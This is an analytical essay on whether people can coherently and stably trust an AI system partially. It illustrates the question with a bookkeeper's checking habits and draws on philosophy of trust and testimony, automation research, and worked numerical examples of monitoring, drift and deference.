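# Is partial trust in an AI system coherent and stable?

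## What partial trust means and what would make it stable

A person partially trusts an AI system when they act on much of what it produces but keep checking some of it. For example, a bookkeeper might use an AI assistant to draft reminders to late payers, explain clauses in a lease and sort the month's expenses into categories. She sends most of the reminders unedited, looks through about one batch of expenses in five, and never files a tax figure without consulting the tax authority's own page.

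Many people seem to trust AI systems partially. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents at every career stage said they were cautious about using a language model's output without reviewing it. Roughly half also said they often or very often consulted these models before documentation or colleagues.

Several philosophers hold that trusting someone means, in part, no longer checking on them. If they are right, the bookkeeper merely relies on her assistant, and "partial trust" is a misnomer or even a contradiction. Partial trust may also be hard to sustain. Checking is tedious and most checks find nothing, so a person who means to keep it up may stop within months. Or one bad error may lead her to give up on the assistant for good.

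### Terms

Psychologists and engineers developed most of the vocabulary for trust in automated systems before chat assistants existed, while studying people who supervise autopilots, ships' navigation systems and process plants. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes intentions, and people act on those intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, people who do not trust a system highly may have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in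 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. How often someone uses a system is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

Checking, or verification, means spending effort to find out whether an output is right before acting on it. Lee and See's definition of trust leaves open whether an attitude that allows checking still counts as trust.

Calibration is the match between a person's estimate of a system's reliability and its actual reliability on the work she gives it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limitations, ties calibration to the model's capability under the conditions users meet in practice. An assistant with an excellent overall record may be weak on the tax rules of one small country, and a bookkeeper there who relied on that record would overestimate it.

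In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two classic failures misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators, some of whom rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

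Raees and Papangelis use the common experimental definition of overreliance, which is accepting incorrect advice. This is easy to count, but it depends on hindsight. A calculation in Biswas (2026), *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, shows the problem. Suppose a system's answers are right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent, and that accepting them unchecked is the user's best option. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, she scores 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 for overreliance despite making no mistake of judgement. The better definition is that a person overrelies when she accepts outputs she should have checked or rejected, given what she could know at the time. This definition is harder to apply because someone has to work out what she should have done.

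### Scope, intensity and weight

Trust can be partial in scope, the range of tasks a person delegates. The bookkeeper hands over letters and keeps tax figures for herself. This is the least puzzling kind of partial trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* observes that people rarely trust anyone completely and that trust is generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Machine operators also limit their trust in this way. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A chat assistant has fewer visible boundaries, because people use the same text box for letters and tax law, so they have to decide for themselves which tasks to trust it with.

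The intensity of trust is how little a person checks within the tasks she has delegated. The bookkeeper, for example, checks one batch of expenses in five. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of AI users and developers, defines trust as a reduced frequency of monitoring. An advantage of this definition is that an observer can measure trust, for instance by recording whether a user verifies a language model's output. One strategy in the model describes partial trust precisely. The user checks every round until the developer has behaved safely for a set number of rounds in a row, then checks only with some fixed probability, and returns to constant checking if a check uncovers unsafe behaviour.

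Weight is how far an output moves a person's belief. The bookkeeper expects a repair to cost 400 pounds, the assistant estimates 800, and she budgets 600, so the estimate has moved her halfway. Experimenters often study weight with what Raees and Papangelis describe as a judge-advisor set-up, in which a person makes the decision and an AI system advises. If the person answers both before and after the advice, the difference between the answers shows how much weight the person gave it.

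A person's trust can be partial in one of these respects and total in another. The bookkeeper sends her letters unread, so her trust there is total in intensity but narrow in scope. She checks one batch of expenses in five and believes the other four entirely, so her trust there is partial in intensity and total in weight. A doctor might consult a diagnostic program on every patient and never look into its workings, but let its verdict shift her own opinion only slightly. Saying that either of them "trusts the system 80 percent" would hide what she does. It would also hide some changes. A user might check as often as before but hand over a dozen new tasks, and a study that recorded only her checks would show no change.

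### Coherence and stability

Partial trust is coherent if a person's attitudes and actions fit together at a given moment. Argument can settle much of whether they do, such as whether the bookkeeper can take the assistant's word that a receipt belongs under travel and also open the receipt to check. A level of reliance is stable if people return to it after small disturbances, such as one error or a run of good answers. Establishing that requires observing people over time.

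Coherence and stability don't imply each other. Someone may insist that she never uses an answer unchecked, yet paste in unchecked answers every working day for ten years. Her habit is stable, but it contradicts what she believes about herself. Someone else may check exactly as much as her beliefs and the effort of checking warrant, but give up within a few months. The software engineers can consistently consult a language model first and then review its output.

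An equilibrium is a level that stays the same unless something disturbs it, and it is stable if departures from it shrink. Suppose the bookkeeper's equilibrium is to check one batch in five. After finding a bad error, she checks every batch for two weeks, then eases back to one in five. After a quiet month she is checking only one in eight, until she notices a small mistake and returns to one in five.

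At an unstable equilibrium, small changes in trust grow. After the quiet month she checks only one batch in eight, so she catches fewer errors. The assistant now looks better to her, so she checks one batch in fifteen, and soon none. After a bad error, she may instead use the assistant less and so see fewer good answers that could restore her trust. Lee and See describe both patterns in people's work with automation. Operators who do not use a system learn little about what it can do, while those who trust it highly may monitor it less, so their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that a slight difference in initial trust may lead one operator to use the automation and another to take manual control, after which their levels of trust move further apart.

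A level of trust that has held for months may therefore still be unstable, if nothing has yet disturbed it. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in AI that governments use, and in the model high trust can be fragile and low trust stable. The paper also distinguishes a shock, which changes trust while the surrounding conditions stay fixed, from a change in the conditions themselves. The model describes whole populations and is not evidence about any single user, but the distinction also applies to individuals. For the bookkeeper, one wrong answer is a shock, while a new version of the assistant or a job with twice the workload is a change in conditions, and there is no reason to expect her trust to return to its old level after such a change.

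Experiments with automation give some reason to expect trust to stabilise. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists as a known regularity that an average person's trust stabilises over repeated interactions with the same automation. However, it may stabilise at full reliance rather than partial trust, and an average can stay constant while some people's trust rises and others' falls.

### Drift and justified change

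If a new version of the assistant makes far fewer mistakes, a bookkeeper who checks its work less may be responding sensibly. Drift is a change in reliance or checking over time that no change in the system's reliability justifies. A sensible adjustment and drift can look identical in a record of her behaviour.

Some invented figures show why. In January the assistant miscategorises 50 of every 1,000 expense items. The bookkeeper checks 300 of them at random and catches 80% of the errors in those, so she finds 12 errors and misses 38. By June she checks only 100 items in 1,000. If the assistant's error rate hasn't changed, she finds 4 errors and misses 46. If it has dropped to 20 in 1,000, she finds one or two and misses about 18. The number of checks falls by the same amount in both cases.

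The share of her checks that find an error is more informative. In January it was 4 percent. If it is still 4 percent in June, the assistant has not improved and she has drifted. If it has dropped to 1.6 percent, the assistant may have improved, or she may still be opening the batches without reading them properly. If the assistant's error rate is still 5 percent but she now catches only 32 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, her checks will also find errors 1.6 percent of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on how people oversee AI agents that carry out tasks for them, warns that a user may go on reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

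To tell drift from justified change, an investigator needs the error rate over time, measured on a random sample that includes outputs the user accepted unread. The investigator also needs the share of outputs the user checks on each task, because a move to easier work could lower the overall share without any drift. The third measurement is the user's detection rate, and the most direct way to get it is to plant known errors and count how many she catches. Few studies have all three. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes that most research on the subject infers overreliance from whether people adopted right or wrong outputs, which cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

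A new user who checks everything because she doesn't know how often the assistant fails is right to check less once she knows, even though the system hasn't changed. But users often have less evidence than they think. Fifty thorough checks that find no errors are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with an error rate of nearly 6 percent. A study that begins on a user's first day should therefore record what she believes about the error rate as well as what she does. If she keeps checking less after that belief has settled, and neither the stakes nor the effort a check takes has changed, learning no longer explains the decline.

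Records from deployed systems can rule out some explanations for growing trust. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that the longest stretches its coding agent Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the whole cause. It could have come from users learning what the agent could do, or from users drifting into greater trust without learning more about it.

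Even a real improvement in a system does not show how much less people should check it. Determining that requires a standard independent of how much people actually check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, by calculating how often an operator should look at each task. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that setting greater reliability alone would not justify less monitoring.

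All these comparisons assume that someone can establish which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many decisions nobody can. Their example is a hiker in fog whose AI tool recommends the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter from a storm. One can check whether the path was shorter, but whether the hiker should have taken it depends on goals and dangers that nobody had listed beforehand. They add that a system may alter its user's preferences, and so change the standard by which she judges it. The bookkeeper's expense categories have right answers, so the objection applies only if she asks something like whether to take on a new client, and there drift may be impossible to measure.

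### Three possible outcomes

Partial trust might turn into full reliance, with checks becoming rarer or less careful while the error rate stayed the same, and no lasting increase in checking after an error was found. It might turn into disuse, with people dropping the assistant after a failure even for tasks where it would still help them. Or it might last, with people checking more after an error and less after a good run, but returning each time to roughly the same level of checking. That level should change if the system gets better or worse, so a user who always checks one output in five, whatever the error rate, is just being rigid.

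A group average can suggest partial trust even when no individual has it. If half of an office stops checking the assistant's work and the other half stops using it, the average user appears to rely on it moderately. Averaging across one person's tasks can mislead in the same way, as when someone accepts every letter from the assistant unread but has stopped using it for expenses. Good evidence that partial trust lasts would have to come from following individual people on each task through at least one serious error and one long run without any.

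## Whether trust can come in degrees

Some argue that partial trust is a contradiction, because to trust someone to do something is, at least partly, to stop asking whether they will do it. A bookkeeper who checks one batch of expenses in five is still asking that question.

### Trust as the end of questioning

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the fullest defence of the idea that trust ends questioning. A novice climber relies on her rope but keeps testing it and telling herself it will hold. An experienced climber concentrates on the climb without thinking about the rope. Both rely on the rope, but only the experienced climber fully trusts it. On this account, to trust X to do P is "to have an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and also to deflect questions about that disposition. The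 attitude saves effort, because people cannot examine everything they depend on. Evidence alone does not produce it. Beginners who know that modern ropes don't break in normal use may still worry, so one climbing coach has them jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them.

The argument against partial trust needs a stricter account of trust than Nguyen's. Dispositions come in degrees, so two people can both trust even if one is more ready to question than the other. Trust also survives an occasional doubt. Someone who trusts a friend about films can suspect a mistake about one film's cast and still believe the friend about the rest. Nguyen also places a third state, non-trust, between trust and distrust. In this state a person neither resists questions nor looks for them. He trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground and non-trusts the average hiking path, where he walks without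 thinking until a bumpy patch makes him look down.

This account allows partial scope, since Nguyen says that trust almost always covers particular functions. It fits partial weight badly, because someone who moves only halfway towards an estimate has not accepted it immediately. Whether partial intensity counts as trust depends on how the bookkeeper treats the batches she had not planned to open. Suppose she glimpses a rather high train fare in one of them. If a hint that small would always make her open the batch, she non-trusts the assistant with expenses. If she lets it pass and keeps to one batch in five, she has the trusting disposition, though a weaker one than a colleague who never opens any. Counting her checks might not distinguish non-trust from this weaker trust.

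The philosopher Arnon Keren bases his account of trust on reasons instead of attitudes. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) describes his view that a person who trusts responds to preemptive reasons against monitoring. A preemptive reason removes other reasons from consideration, rather than being weighed against them as an ordinary reason is. For example, a guest who thinks her host is honest rules out counting the cash in her purse without weighing the trouble of counting it against the loss she might prevent.

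The bookkeeper does make that comparison, and she has an ordinary reason for leaving four batches closed: opening them would take more time than the errors are worth. On Keren's account, she therefore relies on the assistant for expenses without trusting it, however few batches she opens. This objection to partial intensity is stronger than Nguyen's. It does not apply to partial scope, because a reason not to check letters is not a reason not to check tax figures. It also does not settle anything about weight, because it concerns precautions rather than belief. The parallel claim that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons for a belief needs a separate argument.

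Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, ties trust to belief. Her main example is the trust circle, a drama exercise in which one person falls backwards for the others to catch. One student falls because she believes they will catch her. Another doubts it but falls anyway, because showing trust will be good for the group. Hieronymi says the second student only entrusts herself to the others, because the benefit to the group has no bearing on whether they will catch her. The more a person needs such reasons, the less fully she trusts.

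The bookkeeper sends the assistant's letters without reading them, partly because she thinks they are fine and partly because she has no time to write them herself. Only the first reason bears on whether the letters are right, so by Hieronymi's standard she does not fully trust the assistant with them. But she can fall short of that standard by degrees, so Hieronymi's argument makes partial trust coherent while ranking it below full trust. The argument also implies that a person can act on a claim she doubts because it is convenient, but cannot believe the claim for that reason. For example, the bookkeeper might put an uncertain repair estimate into her budget because she needs some figure, but that need cannot be her reason for believing the estimate.

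### Whether monitoring destroys trust

Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped much later work on trust, called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even healthy ones. Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, distinguishes two claims behind remarks like this. The strong claim is that while A monitors B on a task, A is thereby not trusting B with it. Parents who watch their babysitter through a remote camera seem to be an example. The moderate claim is only that monitoring erodes trust. Partial intensity is incoherent if the strong claim is true, but if only the moderate claim is true, it is coherent and may not last.

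Gordon's evidence against the moderate claim comes from couples therapy. After an affair, the unfaithful partner's promises count for little, so therapists often support a period of checking phones, receipts and whereabouts. As the checks keep turning up nothing, trust can return. Gordon also describes an experienced colleague shadowing a new intelligence officer until the officer has proved competent. Someone who checks all of an AI assistant's work in the first month of using it is doing much the same.

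The therapy cases also cast doubt on the strong claim. A woman who checks that the partner who betrayed her came straight home may still trust him a little, since otherwise she would have left. Gordon suggests that her checking differs from the parents' because she is also trying to restore the relationship.

These examples give only limited support to the bookkeeper, because the monitoring in them is supposed to end. The therapists Gordon cites set a time limit and warn that a couple who never stop checking may get stuck. The bookkeeper has no date for stopping and no damaged relationship to repair.

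A better defence of her practice starts from the usual explanation of why monitoring and trust conflict: trusting means accepting that the other party could let you down, and monitoring removes that vulnerability. Checking one batch in five removes only a fifth of it if the errors are spread evenly and she catches all those in the batches she opens. She accepts the risk from the other four. The explanation therefore counts against checking everything, but much less against checking a sample. Baier's later work also leaves room for some checking. In a 2013 passage that Loi and colleagues quote, she describes trust as "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and speaks of minimal audits.

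The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* also treats negligible monitoring as compatible with trust, and it distinguishes monitoring from planning for failure. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager to drive carefully, but a parent who follows in a second car doesn't have that trust. Insurance limits the damage from an accident, while following is an attempt to prevent one. By this standard, the bookkeeper can back up her ledger or cap the payments the assistant may prepare without trusting the assistant any less.

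The bookkeeper's case also lacks part of the harm that monitoring does to trust between people. A babysitter who discovers the camera may take offence and behave differently afterwards, but opening a batch of expenses does not insult the assistant. Checking could damage trust only by affecting the bookkeeper herself, for example if looking for errors made her more anxious about the batches she leaves closed.

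### A numerical measure of trust

Loi and colleagues turn the idea of economising on monitoring into a measure. They say X relies on Y for a goal when the two share the goal, X thinks the chance of reaching it is above zero and depends partly on what Y is like, and the arrangement covers that goal for a limited time. Monitoring is the resources X spends on checking whether Y is doing the job and stepping in if not. The measure uses only the amount X plans to spend at the outset, written m.

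The stakes are what X expects to gain on balance:

S(m) = p(m) × G − (1 − p(m)) × L

Here G is the gain if Y succeeds, L is the loss if Y fails, and p(m) is the probability of success X expects with monitoring m. Trust is then a property of any reliance with positive stakes, and it satisfies two axioms. Trust decreases with more monitoring if X's view of Y's reliability stays the same, and increases with higher stakes if monitoring stays the same.

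Many formulas satisfy these axioms. One of the simplest is

T(m) = 1 / (1 + I(m))

where I(m) is the area under the curve 1/S between zero and m. The formula rests on the assumption that a little extra monitoring takes away more trust when there is more to lose, and also when the stakes are lower. With no monitoring the area is zero and trust is 1, which Loi and colleagues call full trust. They call everything below 1 partial trust.

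In their example, a chief executive named Claire gives her team a project that would gain $150,000 if it succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed. She thinks the team has a 60 percent chance with no monitoring, so the stakes start at $50,000. Each dollar of monitoring raises the chance by the same amount until success is certain. She plans to spend $65,000, which brings her confidence to 86 percent and the stakes to $115,000. The area is then ln(115,000 / 50,000), or about 0.83, and her trust is 1 / 1.83, or 55 percent of full trust. Applying the same formula to other budgets shows how the measure behaves:

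| Planned monitoring | Claire's confidence of success | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | 1.00 |
| $10,000 | 64% | 0.85 |
| $25,000 | 70% | 0.71 |
| $65,000 | 86% | 0.55 |
| $100,000 | 100% | 0.48 |
| $250,000 | 100% | 0.32 |

Trust falls fastest over the first few thousand dollars, then more slowly, and it never reaches zero. Meanwhile, Claire becomes more confident that the work will come out right, which is different from trusting the people doing it. Similarly, a bookkeeper who checks every batch may be sure of her accounts but trust her assistant very little.

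The top row of the table shows a weakness in the formula, which gives full trust whenever there is no monitoring and the stakes are positive. With Claire's figures, a 41 percent chance of success would be enough for full trust. Loi and colleagues describe a worker so forgetful that supervising him is pointless, whose employer leaves him alone with simple tasks. The formula would assign this employer full trust, although she leaves the worker alone only because he is unreliable. Loi and colleagues accept that high trust can arise from circumstances and not from a belief that someone is trustworthy. Keren would presumably say that the employer does not trust the worker at all.

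The figure of 55 percent also depends on a parameter that controls how fast monitoring reduces trust. Loi and colleagues propose to estimate this parameter by asking Claire how much she trusts her team at very low levels of monitoring, so the measure depends partly on self-report. Another setting they discuss gives 43 percent for the same plan. Because the measure fixes monitoring in advance, it can represent someone who checks more after finding an error only as a series of separate arrangements.

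The measure covers only intensity. Loi and colleagues treat scope as a separate quantity and leave aside trust in what someone says, which is the kind of trust that weight applies to. They show how to define partial intensity consistently and put a number on it. Nguyen and Keren could each accept every figure in the table as a measure of reliance, so the result does not show that either is wrong about what trust is.

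### Trusting with one thing and not another

Philosophers sort statements about trust by how many places they have to fill. "X is trusting" has one place and describes someone's attitude to people in general. "X trusts Y" has two and describes an attitude to a particular person. "X trusts Y to do Z" adds a third place for a task.

Three-place trust can be limited in scope without difficulty. A car owner can trust her mechanic to give an honest quote but not to deliver her post, because these are different tasks. The bookkeeper makes the same kind of distinction between letters and tax figures. The arguments about questioning and monitoring don't count against limiting trust in this way.

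However, Faulkner's *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* (2015) argues that three-place trust, in which X trusts Y to do something, is not fundamental. If X trusts Y, there must be something X trusts Y to do, but X can trust Y with one task without trusting Y more generally. Infants also trust their mothers without thinking about tasks. Faulkner concludes that the basic attitude is towards a person, and that someone who loses it distrusts that person, with no neutral state in between. A car owner who trusts her mechanic does not seek a second quote, because she presumes the first is honest. Once she can no longer presume this, she distrusts him. If trust in an AI system worked the same way, a user who stopped taking the system's good performance for granted would already distrust it.

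D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, replies that the mechanic example concerns trust that someone had and then lost, so it does not show that everyone who lacks trust is distrustful. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. Even losing trust can leave someone with an open mind. For example, someone may learn that a person with a perfect record never had a feasible alternative to being reliable. The record is then little evidence of the person's character, but it is no reason for suspicion either. Similarly, a bookkeeper might learn that her assistant's impressive test scores came from questions it had seen in training. She would then have less reason to trust it and no particular reason to distrust it.

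This reply seems right, and it preserves the middle ground. But D'Cruz also observes that while people can easily confine trust to one domain, distrust tends to spread. Suppose a handyman offers to rewire a house and the owner doubts that he can. She now has reason to doubt that he knows his own limits, and therefore to doubt his offer to do the plumbing. Similarly, a user who notices a chat assistant giving a wrong tax rate in the same assured tone as a correct rule of grammar has reason to discount that tone on every subject. So a limit on the scope of trust may be easier to keep if it is set before any serious error than if it is set in response to one.

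### Trust or mere reliance

Faulkner's basic attitude includes presumptions about the other person's goodwill, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly presume the goodwill of a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones as writing in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Katherine Hawley holds that betrayal requires a commitment. A shelf makes no commitments, so if it gives way under a vase, its owner may be annoyed but has no cause to feel betrayed. Jones's wording leaves room for artificial agents, but it does not settle whether today's assistants have a will or can make commitments.

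For Hieronymi, trust also depends on how a person relies on a speaker. Someone who believes a friend's claim only because the friend's statements are usually accurate is treating the friend "like a good thermometer", which is not trust. The bookkeeper who accepts the assistant's expense categories because it rarely gets them wrong is relying on it in the same way.

Nguyen disagrees with restricting trust to agents. People who have lived through earthquakes say the ground betrayed them, and people with failing memories say their memory did. He argues that people build some things, such as online calendars and search engines, so deeply into how they think and act that a failure feels like the failure of a part of themselves, even if the thing has no will. He rejects the objection that such feelings are really aimed at the manufacturer, because a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants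 to know about that rope and its history of use, not the maker's intentions. A bookkeeper can likewise think well of the company that built her AI assistant and still wonder whether the assistant is reliable on her country's tax rules.

Faulkner, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a middle position by separating predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust means relying on another party and believing that they will deliver. Affective trust includes an expectation that they ought to deliver, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed. People can place predictive trust in an AI system whether or not it has a will.

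This dispute matters less to the coherence of partial trust than one might expect. If people can only rely on AI systems, not trust them, "partial trust in AI" is a misnomer, but the bookkeeper's practice is still coherent, since none of these philosophers holds that reliance excludes checking. If people can trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense, the argument from questioning applies to her, but it is compatible with limits on scope and degrees of readiness to question. Under that argument, she would be inconsistent only if she claimed to accept every expense category without question and also opened batches to see whether they were right.

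### Unquestioning on one task, questioning on the next

The bookkeeper can avoid that contradiction by taking different attitudes to different tasks, as Nguyen does to different kinds of ground. She sends letters without question and looks up every tax figure. Once a quarter she reviews whether she is still dividing the tasks correctly.

Nguyen's example of a memory researcher named Esi suggests that a review need not bring back the questioning that trust was supposed to end. Esi studies how memory fails and suspects that her own is no better than other people's, yet she acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Doubting a source in general is different from doubting it on a given occasion. Nguyen also compares trust to an intention, such as a plan to eat at a certain restaurant, which people do not reconsider every time their preferences shift a little. A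 fixed review date can protect the bookkeeper's trust in a similar way, because she can put off a small doubt until then.

The review does have to look at particular letters for evidence. If she reads thirty letters from the past quarter, she questions those thirty. On Nguyen's account this need not end her trust, because a disposition can lapse for an afternoon and then return. However, she finds any mistakes only after the letters have gone out, which may be acceptable for payment reminders but not for a tax return.

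Her trust in the letters is then incomplete, since she is open to evidence against it. On one view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, all rational trust is incomplete in this way, because trusting rationally means revising one's estimate of someone as new evidence comes in.

Trusting a system with only some tasks is difficult in practice because a trusted task can include an untrusted one. A reminder to a late payer, for example, may include interest calculated under a statute. The bookkeeper would want to check that legal figure, but she saves effort by sending letters unread, so she will not notice it. She therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on her reading the letters, such as a filter that holds back every letter containing a percentage or a sum that does not match the original invoice.

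## How far an AI's word should move a belief

The bookkeeper moved halfway towards her assistant's estimate for the repair and budgeted 600 pounds, which may have given its word too much weight or too little. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have worked on how far a speaker's word should move a hearer. This work, on what they call testimony, is mainly about human speakers, but some epistemologists have since extended it to machines.

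### Whether belief needs evidence about the speaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker's testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it.

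Some reductionists ask only for evidence that people generally tell the truth. Critics reply that the reliability of testimony varies too much for that to be enough. A person's friends may be reliable about the music they like and unreliable about politics, and a chat assistant may likewise be reliable about grammar and unreliable about tax law. Other reductionists ask for evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the kind of subject in question. The bookkeeper can get such evidence about expense categories by comparing the assistant's work with the receipts, but not by asking the assistant how accurate it is.

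Opponents find this too demanding. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows nothing about the stranger. A new user of an AI assistant seems to be in a similar position, except that a wrong answer may take longer to discover. The traveller will find out within a few streets whether the stranger was right, but someone who asks an assistant about a tax deadline may not find out for a year.

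Reid's case for a default right to believe rests on human nature: people tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. It is doubtful that this covers AI. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because it takes no responsibility for what it asserts. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, argues that people who form beliefs and make decisions based on AI outputs already treat those outputs as testimony. They adjust how much they believe them by domain, difficulty and track record. This seems true of careful users, but the stricter reductionists also recommend adjusting for domain and track record, so it gives little support to a default right.

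Fluent errors weaken the default right further. The right lapses when the hearer has a reason for doubt, and people often give such reasons by the way they talk. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, observes that AI systems lack these markers of failure, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Suppose a tenth of a colleague's answers are wrong, and he hesitates over half of the wrong ones but none of the right ones. When he answers without hesitating, the chance that he is wrong is 5 in 95, or about 5 percent. An assistant with the same error rate might hedge on only one wrong answer in ten and on none of the right ones. The chance that one of its unhedged answers is wrong is 9 in 99, or about 9 percent, so the user learns almost nothing from the absence of hedging.

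Reductionists have a related problem. Psychological research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people are poor at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false, so a user who had to get her reasons for belief from inspecting each answer would rarely have good ones. She doesn't need that skill to use a record of how often the assistant has been right on similar questions. Both camps therefore have to rely on track records for a source like this. Reductionists need them for the positive reasons they require, and anti-reductionists need them because little else would reveal a reason for doubt. Neither position settles how far a given record should move a belief.

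### Replacing one's own reasons

One answer is that I should fully adopt the belief of a good enough source. Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for practical authorities, such as governments, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Zagzebski (2014) writes in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". On her view, I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working the matter out myself.

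This parallels, for belief, Keren's idea that trust gives people preemptive reasons not to monitor. It doesn't require the authority to have a will. Zagzebski says a GPS can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks authority between people has an interpersonal side that navigation systems lack.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that they can have genuine expertise and rejects the idea that people are obliged to rely on accurate ones. Replying to a similar objection, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert. The main argument for preemption does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only that the AI system be more accurate than the person relying on it.

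Raz's version of that argument concerns someone who makes up his own mind, then gives some extra weight to the authority's verdict. Where he still contradicts the authority, he keeps making mistakes at his old, higher rate, so he would do better to follow the authority every time.

Some figures make this concrete. Suppose a user answers yes/no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and an AI system does so 90 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 questions, the results would on average be:

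| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 |

The user and the AI disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. A user who always follows the AI gets 90 right. One who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets 63 + 17 = 80 on average, halfway between her own score of 70 and the AI's 90. In general, if she doesn't know which disagreements she has got right, each tenth of them that she settles in her own favour lowers her score by two.

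Keren objects that a believer can also suspend judgment. If the user does so on all 34 disagreements, she holds 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones. Compared with following the AI, she gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones. Suspending judgment is therefore better if a false belief is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also suspend judgment, and that the user should then do the same. But she accepts that someone who hates error more than she loves truth may reasonably suspend judgment more often. For example, a bookkeeper can leave a disputed expense uncategorised until she has seen the receipt.

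The user can also score above 90 percent if she can tell which disagreements she has got right. Suppose she overrides the AI on 5 of the 34 because she remembers those transactions, and she is right on 4. Her score rises from 90 to 93 percent. If she instead overrides it on 5 where its answer only feels wrong to her, and that feeling is no better than chance, she will be right on roughly one and her score will fall to about 87 percent.

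Jennifer Lackey has defended a policy of this sort, deferring to an authority except when certain it is wrong. Bokros, whose 2021 model of deference Lange cites, replies that this presupposes a reliable way to spot the authority's mistakes. Anyone who has one is the better judge of those claims, so the supposed authority was never one for her on those claims. The two sides disagree more about the word "authority" than about what to do. Both would have the bookkeeper overrule the assistant about a dinner she attended, but not on a hunch with no record behind it.

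### Adding one's own reasons

Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend versions of the total evidence view, on which an authority's word is one reason to weigh with the rest. Jäger's argument in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) rests partly on the value of understanding. He thinks a good authority helps people reconsider their own reasons and doesn't just give them a conclusion. An assistant can do this for the bookkeeper by explaining why a cost counts as travel, if the explanation is sound.

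Taking her own view into account also makes the user's confidence more accurate, a benefit the track-record argument leaves out because it counts only right and wrong answers. In the example above, when the user and the AI agree, they are right 63 times in 66, or 95 percent of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 27 times in 34, or 79 percent. So the user should always give the AI's answer, but with 95 percent confidence when her own view matches and 79 percent when it doesn't. If she ignored her own view and stayed at 90 percent throughout, her Brier score (the average squared gap between a probability and the truth, where lower is better) would be 0.090 instead of 0.084.

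The gain is small, but it shows that a weaker judge's opinion can help identify when a stronger judge is likely to be wrong. The track-record argument does not rule this out, though the weaker judge still should not overrule the stronger one at random.

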